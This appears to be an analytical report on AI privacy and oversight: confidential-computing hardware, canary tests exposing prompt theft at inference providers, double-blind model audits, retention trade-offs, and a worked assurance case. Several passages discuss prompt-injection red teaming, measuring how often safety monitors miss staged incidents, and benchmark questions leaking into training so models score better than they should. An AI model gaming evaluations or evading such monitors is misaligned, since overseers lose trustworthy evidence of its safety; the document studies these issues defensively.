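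Anthropic's white paper describes a design that people can criticise, but customers can't use it to verify anything about a prompt sent to Claude today. In September Anthropic announced a separate scheme that stores business customers' data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, and sends alerts from automated monitoring directly to them. This gives customers control over the stored copies, but it wouldn't by itself hide a prompt from the server that runs the model.

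### Testing the promise of zero data retention

Most AI services don't run on protected hardware. Many instead promise zero data retention, meaning they won't keep a customer's prompts and answers after processing the request. Large customers care about retention, and Kerner cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its retention policy. But customers normally can't tell whether a provider has deleted their data.

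*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports a test that doesn't need the provider's cooperation. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and fake credentials, such as login keys for empty Amazon cloud accounts. Each link and credential appeared in only one prompt, so any use of it showed which prompt had leaked.

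The researchers found that attackers had broken into three inference providers, companies that run models for others. None of the three knew until Dragos told them, and the earliest break-in dated from mid-July. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest break-in. During a few short periods in late October, the attacker stole every request that Dragos sent to the affected provider, including a couple of hundred keys. Some of those requests had been rejected before they reached a model, so the attacker was probably copying traffic as it arrived.

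Some of the stolen requests carried a zero data retention flag, but Moore wrote that such a flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside. The providers may still have kept their promise not to retain data, because a thief who copies incoming traffic can take a prompt that the provider later deletes.

Other findings look more like broken promises. The systems of one Chinese AI lab, which Dragos didn't name, opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of the prompts marked for zero data retention or no data collection. Software can open links without a person reading the prompt, but in one case somebody posted a secret link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent it, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first few characters of that link, so whoever posted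 it must have had a stored copy.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, has explained similar behaviour in its own systems. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, stored them in logs and opened some of them automatically. Some of those requests carried the zero data retention flag. MiniMax said it had found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties, and that it had disabled the mechanism on the routes where it had confirmed the problem.

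Prompts can also pass through companies the customer has never heard of. Dragos found one service that quietly forwarded some requests to a marketplace where resellers compete on price. Sellers could turn on logging and keep whatever passed through. One seller, using a home internet connection in France, manually tried passwords from two of the planted prompts. A company's privacy promise offers little protection if the company forwards prompts to someone who never made that promise.

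A planted secret that nobody uses is much weaker evidence than one that somebody uses. Suppose a thief copies one prompt in 100 and tries one in ten of the keys in those prompts. Only one planted key in 1,000 would reveal the theft, so researchers would need to send that provider about 3,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of detecting it. A thief who wanted business plans instead of login keys might never trigger the test. The true number of break-ins could therefore be higher than three.

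OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many inference providers, responded on 22 November. It removed three providers and withdrew zero data retention status from 125 endpoints, which are providers' access points for particular models. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some endpoints lost this status only as a precaution. OpenRouter said that nobody had broken into its own systems and that it would adapt the Dragos method for continuous testing. By 1 December it had not named the providers it removed.

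### How two protected services leaked

Miller reports that one of the three was apparently Phala, which runs models only in TEEs and whose main selling point is that customers don't have to trust it. The attackers first got into a monitoring dashboard that the protected hardware didn't cover. The server they reached was running in a developer bypass mode meant for testing. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had previously reported similar cases in which Phala's customer traffic passed through software in that mode.

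Miller argues that the hardware should have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. That is probably right, but it doesn't help a customer who couldn't tell whether Phala had. A valid certificate describes only one server. Suppose a provider has 100 servers, 99 of them properly protected, and a customer checks one at random before signing a contract. The check will succeed 99% of the time, but one request in 100 could still go to the unprotected server. The customer would have to check the server behind every request, which is difficult when requests go through an intermediary such as OpenRouter.

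An attacker also broke into NEAR AI in November, but the protection there was on. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) explains that the attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running models, and gained control of software inside the protected environment. On 8 November they could have watched requests as one server processed them, including requests in confidential mode. They also downloaded account details for about 100 users, and chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents that ran on older servers outside any TEE.

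NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had reached stored conversations or uploaded files. It fixed the flaw on all its servers and reported it to the SGLang project. In its report, NEAR AI acknowledges that confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment". A customer who checked the certificate beforehand would have found that it matched, because the server was running exactly the program that NEAR AI had published, which contained the flaw.

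Attestation can show which code a particular machine loaded, but it can't show that the code is sound, as NEAR AI's customers found, or that every request went to an attested machine, as Phala's customers found. These doubts are still much narrower than those about a bare promise of zero data retention, and outsiders can investigate both if the provider publishes enough.

Phala's case also shouldn't be read as evidence that protected services are less secure than others. Miller estimates that these services handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, yet they account for one of the three removals. That share looks high, but three cases are too few to support a rate, and providers with little traffic may differ from large ones in other ways, such as the size of their security teams.

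### Who reads the published code

The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed the code of every version of the software since July. In August it noted that some of SGLang's administrative functions didn't require a password, and in September that only one other program protected them from outside access. It didn't realise that an attacker could get past that program or what they could do next, and its own account of the incident admitted that its audits had "recorded the open door" and missed the rest.

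This is a better record than outsiders usually have after a break-in. They can look up what NEAR AI was running that week and compare it with warnings from months earlier, without relying on the company's account. The episode also shows that a published warning does little good unless someone who can fix the problem acts on it.

A security researcher known as KTibow reported another problem, a design flaw in the encrypted service of Venice, a company that resells private inference. The flaw could let an insider, or someone who had broken into Venice's servers, read the answers customers received. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including Miller's, had missed it. If each review had an independent 50% chance of catching the flaw, all four would miss it only about 6% of the time. Either the reviews had a lower than 50% chance of catching it, or the reviewers tended to miss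 the same things.

Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, a 2025 review of a component that NEAR AI, Phala and Venice all depend on. He knows of no provider that pays outsiders to find flaws in this software, although Brundage and colleagues recommended bounties in 2020. A customer who wants to rely on attestation should therefore ask who has read the code, when, and whether the provider fixed what they found.

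### Attacks on the hardware, and private messages

Even sound code depends on the chip that protects it. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on servers with current Intel and AMD protection. The attack requires physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment. The researchers recovered secret keys from the protected machines, including keys used for attestation. Anyone who holds an attestation key can sign a convincing certificate for an unprotected server. Other attacks use side channels, indirect clues such as how long a computation takes.

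Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to stop physical attacks. This is a reasonable limit for a company that rents servers in a well-guarded data centre and mainly fears hackers. It is less reassuring for a customer who fears the data centre's operator, because the operator has the physical access that the attack requires. With a TEE, that customer no longer has to trust the operator's software, but must still trust its guards and technicians.

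The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, questions whether such hardware is good enough for private messages. In apps such as Signal and WhatsApp, end-to-end encryption gives people a mathematical guarantee that the company carrying their messages can't read them. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) worry less about AI features that run entirely on the phone than about those that need more computing power and send the content to a company's server. Technology companies offer TEEs as the solution for these features.

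Daly and colleagues at Google are more optimistic. They write that TEEs allow companies to move work from phones to servers while maintaining privacy guarantees, though they acknowledge that current hardware has known limitations. The two positions differ partly because they compare TEEs with different alternatives. A business that already sends its prompts to an AI provider in readable form gains protection by moving to a TEE. Someone who uses an encrypted messaging app loses some protection if their messages are processed in one, because the privacy of messages that were readable only on two phones now also depends on a chip manufacturer, a data centre and a program that few people have audited.

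The sender of a message may have no say in whether it goes to a server. If the recipient's phone sends the conversation to one for a summary, the sender's words are included, and only the recipient's phone can check the certificate.

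## How the three mechanisms help and hinder one another

The privacy hardware that stops an AI company from reading its customers' prompts can also stop it from reading a tester's questions, which makes red teaming more trustworthy. But a company that can't read what passes through its service has little to investigate after an incident.

### What incidents and red teams can teach each other

An incident shows something that attackers or models have already done, which a red team would otherwise have to guess. A developer can turn the incident into a test, as Anthropic did with one of its 2026 intrusions.

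Incidents also give some indication of how good the red team is. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, note that developers who treat failed attacks as evidence of safety are assuming their red team finds dangerous strategies about as well as real users would. That assumption looks reasonable if most real incidents involve methods the red team had already tried, but if incidents keep involving methods it did not anticipate, its failure to find problems is weaker evidence of safety.

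Red teams can improve monitoring in turn. Each attack that works in a test gives engineers an example that their monitors should catch. A red team can also measure how much the monitors miss by staging incidents without warning the staff on call. Suppose it stages 50 unauthorised actions and the monitors catch 30, or 60%. If the company's log contains six real incidents, there were probably about ten. But the red team can stage only incidents it can imagine, and monitors are likely to do worse on those nobody imagined, so ten may well be too low.

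### An audit that hides both the test and the model

If a developer sees an evaluator's questions, those questions may end up in the next model's training data, by accident or on purpose, and the model will then score better than it should. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. Evaluators could avoid the problem by running the model on their own computers, but developers rarely hand over their weights, which are valuable to competitors. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that many proposals for secure audits protect only the developer. Two proposals that use zero-knowledge proofs, for instance, assume that the developer can see the entire audit.

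OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has built a system called PySyft that protects both sides. A double-blind audit with PySyft works like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator can each share a mock version of their material, such as a fake model or made-up questions in the right format, so that the other side can write code that will work with the real thing.
2. One of them rents a protected server. This gives that party the power to switch the server off, but no other privileges.
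3. Both use attestation to check which software the server is running.
4. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, along with the code each side needs. Nothing runs until both have approved the code.
5. The server puts the questions to the model and sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should have them. It then shuts down.

The code itself may contain trade secrets, which makes the fourth step difficult. PySyft lets each side hide parts of its code if those parts call only functions from an approved list. The list could include a function that adds two tables of numbers, because it can't send anything out of the server, but not one that opens a network connection.

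*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first pilot, which OpenMined ran in 2024 with Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). Neither side risked anything secret, because Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. About 96% of that time was spent reaching agreement, and the other 71 seconds went on moving the data, running the model and returning the results.

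The 2026 pilots used real confidential material. AVERI, the non-profit that Miles Brundage runs, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these questions before, and they covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers.

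Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, also write that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts, which is a little too strong for these pilots. Rewriting Gemini to use only open components would have taken too much work, so AVERI agreed to let some of Google's code run uninspected. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. The usual argument for this hardware is that a cloud company and a chip manufacturer would have to collude to read the data. In these pilots the cloud company was also the developer under test, so the evaluators still had to trust Google more than the name "double-blind" suggests.

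Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, based on a figure from the chip manufacturer Nvidia, and say that legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck. Developing the system was expensive. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records a grant of $10,943,400 over two years, but later audits can reuse the software, so this isn't the price of a single audit. Larger models will cost more to test because they need many protected chips working together, while the Gemini pilot needed only one.

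The technical report on the 2026 pilots gives no scores and doesn't say how many questions the evaluators asked. It is therefore good evidence that two organisations can run such an audit, but no evidence about how safe Gemini is. Even a high score would have been limited evidence of safety, since MLCommons warns that doing well on AILuminate doesn't mean a model is safe.

Secrecy can also hide mistakes in an audit. NIST advises evaluators to read test transcripts for signs of cheating, which they can't do if the server releases only a total score. AVERI avoided this problem because its staff received and judged the answers. If a developer learns only that its model failed 12% of the questions, it can't fix those failures or challenge the judge. The evaluator could show it a few of the failed questions, but would then have to replace them in future tests.

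### The record that private services don't keep

A service with zero data retention can check each conversation as it happens, but it can't compare it with earlier ones. This helps attackers who split a task into harmless-looking requests. Someone planning a cyberattack might ask about a software flaw on Monday, a scanning tool on Wednesday and a way to hide network traffic on Friday. Each request could come from an ordinary security worker, and only the sequence looks suspicious.

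Anthropic gave this kind of reason for ending zero data retention on its most capable models in June 2026. According to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company keeps all prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offers these models, then deletes them unless there is a safety investigation or a legal duty to keep them. Businesses with sensitive data objected.

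Thirty days may also be too short to investigate some incidents. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip its model had sent to the Philadelphia police, and about seven months to find the January intrusion. If those events had happened in customers' conversations under the 30-day rule, the records would have been deleted before anyone looked for them.

A company can store less data by keeping only the conversations that a classifier flags as suspicious. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS does this for most OpenAI models on its cloud platform but keeps all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, storing the data for up to 30 days in either case. Suppose a service handles ten million conversations, of which 1,000 involve misuse, and the classifier flags 80% of those and 0.5% of the harmless ones. The company would store about 50,800 conversations instead of ten million. But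 it would fail to store 200 of the conversations involving misuse, and more than 98% of those it did store would be harmless.

### What each compromise gives up

There are at least four ways to keep some ability to investigate without letting the provider's staff read everything:

| Arrangement | Can it find patterns across customers? | Can it help reconstruct an incident? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
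| Automated checks on a protected server | Yes, if the software remembers something about earlier requests | Only as far as the alert describes it | A person's judgement of whether an alert is right |
| Logs held by the customer | Not unless customers share them | Yes, if the customer cooperates | Independence from the customer, who may be the culprit |
| Aggregate statistics | Yes, if the pattern is large | No | Any view of individual cases |
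| Sealed logs | Only after someone opens them | Yes, until the provider deletes them | The promise that no copy exists |

OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen different compromises. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that in August OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system for monitoring safety without retaining customers' prompts and answers. It is meant to spot misuse spread across many requests. OpenAI's software still has to read the prompts even if its employees can't, so customers have to trust that software. The software must also carry some information from one request to the next, and customers should ask what it keeps and for how long.

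Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards leaves the data in customers' own cloud accounts. It reached public beta in November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). The scheme suits a bank that wants to catch a rogue employee, but it is poorly suited to catching a criminal gang that has set up a company to get access, because the gang would control the evidence against it. The provider could detect later changes by keeping a fingerprint of each day's log, but a customer could still delete the whole log and blame an accident.

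Aggregate statistics could show a sudden rise in dangerous requests. Suppose a provider publishes the weekly number of customers who asked about nerve agents, with differential privacy at ε = 1. The noise would typically change the count by about one, so a jump from 40 customers to 400 would be obvious. But an investigator couldn't identify those customers from the count.

Sealed logs can identify them. The provider encrypts the log and splits the key among, say, itself, the customer and an outside auditor, so that any two of them can open it. The parties agree in advance on what justifies opening it. Anthropic's scheme has a broadly similar condition. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reports that the company will analyse some data when there is "substantial evidence" of misuse. That phrase could cover almost anything unless someone outside the company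 can see how often it is applied. Because a sealed log still exists, a court could order the parties to open it, or thieves could steal enough of the key to do so.

Combining automated checks with a sealed log would probably work best for powerful models. The checks could flag problems, and the log, kept for several months, would let investigators find out what happened. The provider should publish how many logs it opened and why. A customer whose main fear is a court order would still be better off with true zero retention.

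### A worked assurance case

An assurance case is useful when a company makes a broad claim that no single test could settle. Clymer and colleagues discuss its use for catastrophic risks. The developer first describes what it wants to deploy, then replaces the claim that the system "won't cause a catastrophe" with specific outcomes it must rule out. The same method works for more ordinary products.

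Suppose a company sells Fern, an invented assistant that answers patients' questions and summarises letters for doctors' practices. Fern runs on protected hardware and keeps no conversations. The company claims that "this assistant is safe and keeps your data private". That claim could be split into six smaller ones:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden instructions in a letter seldom hijack Fern | Outside red teamers made 600 independent attempts and none worked | Good: a success rate below 0.5%, with 95% confidence, for attacks like these |
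| 2. Patients seldom get dangerous advice | Three complaints from practices | **None** |
| 3. Fern doesn't reveal the patient records it was trained on | Fine-tuning with ε = 1 per patient, and an outside audit that found no violation | Good for those records, **none** for anything the original model had memorised |
| 4. The company's staff can't read conversations | Attestation before every request, and an outside review of the published code | Good, if the chip is secure and the reviewers missed nothing |
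| 5. Customers get the version that the red team tested | The same fingerprint in the red team's report and the attestation certificate | Good, if the chip is secure |
| 6. Fern has had no serious incidents | The company's incident log, its yearly safety report and a letter from its auditor | Weak, because all three depend on the log |

The second claim matters most to patients, but none of the three mechanisms supports it. The red team looked for ways to attack Fern, not for errors in its answers to ordinary questions. Three complaints are weak evidence because a patient who gets bad advice may not realise it, and Fern keeps no conversations that a doctor could check. The company could ask volunteers to share their conversations. If doctors read 2,000 of these and found no dangerous advice, the rate of such advice would probably be below 0.15%, at least for people willing to volunteer.

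The main claim is true only if all six smaller claims are. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers can give each claim a probability and combine them. If each of Fern's six claims had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only about 53%. The company can reasonably say that Fern resisted a serious attempt to hijack it and that staff can't read conversations, but it shouldn't yet say that Fern is safe.

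### Why the same log can't count three times

Three documents support the sixth claim, but the safety report and the auditor's letter both take their facts from the incident log. If an incident were missing from the log, it would be missing from the other two as well.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Fern has had a serious incident, and that the log would miss it half the time. A clean log has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, so the reader should lower the estimate to 33%. The second and third documents should not lower it further, because they would look the same whether the log was right or wrong. Treating all three as separate evidence would multiply the odds by 0.5 three times and wrongly lower the estimate to 11%. Finding nothing in a separate source, such as the practices' own records of complaints, would lower the estimate to 20% if that source also missed half of all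 incidents and was independent of the log.

The same evidence can properly support two claims. Attestation supports both the fourth and fifth claims, so anyone who stole an attestation key could defeat both at once. If each claim has a 90% chance of being true and both depend entirely on the chip, the chance that both are true is 90%, not the 81% that multiplying would give.

Companies have little reason to check whether separate pieces of evidence in their own assurance cases rely on the same source. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators also review a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, much as a court hears both sides. Someone writing the risk case for Fern would probably start with the missing evidence about medical advice, then ask the auditor what it had checked besides the company's log.
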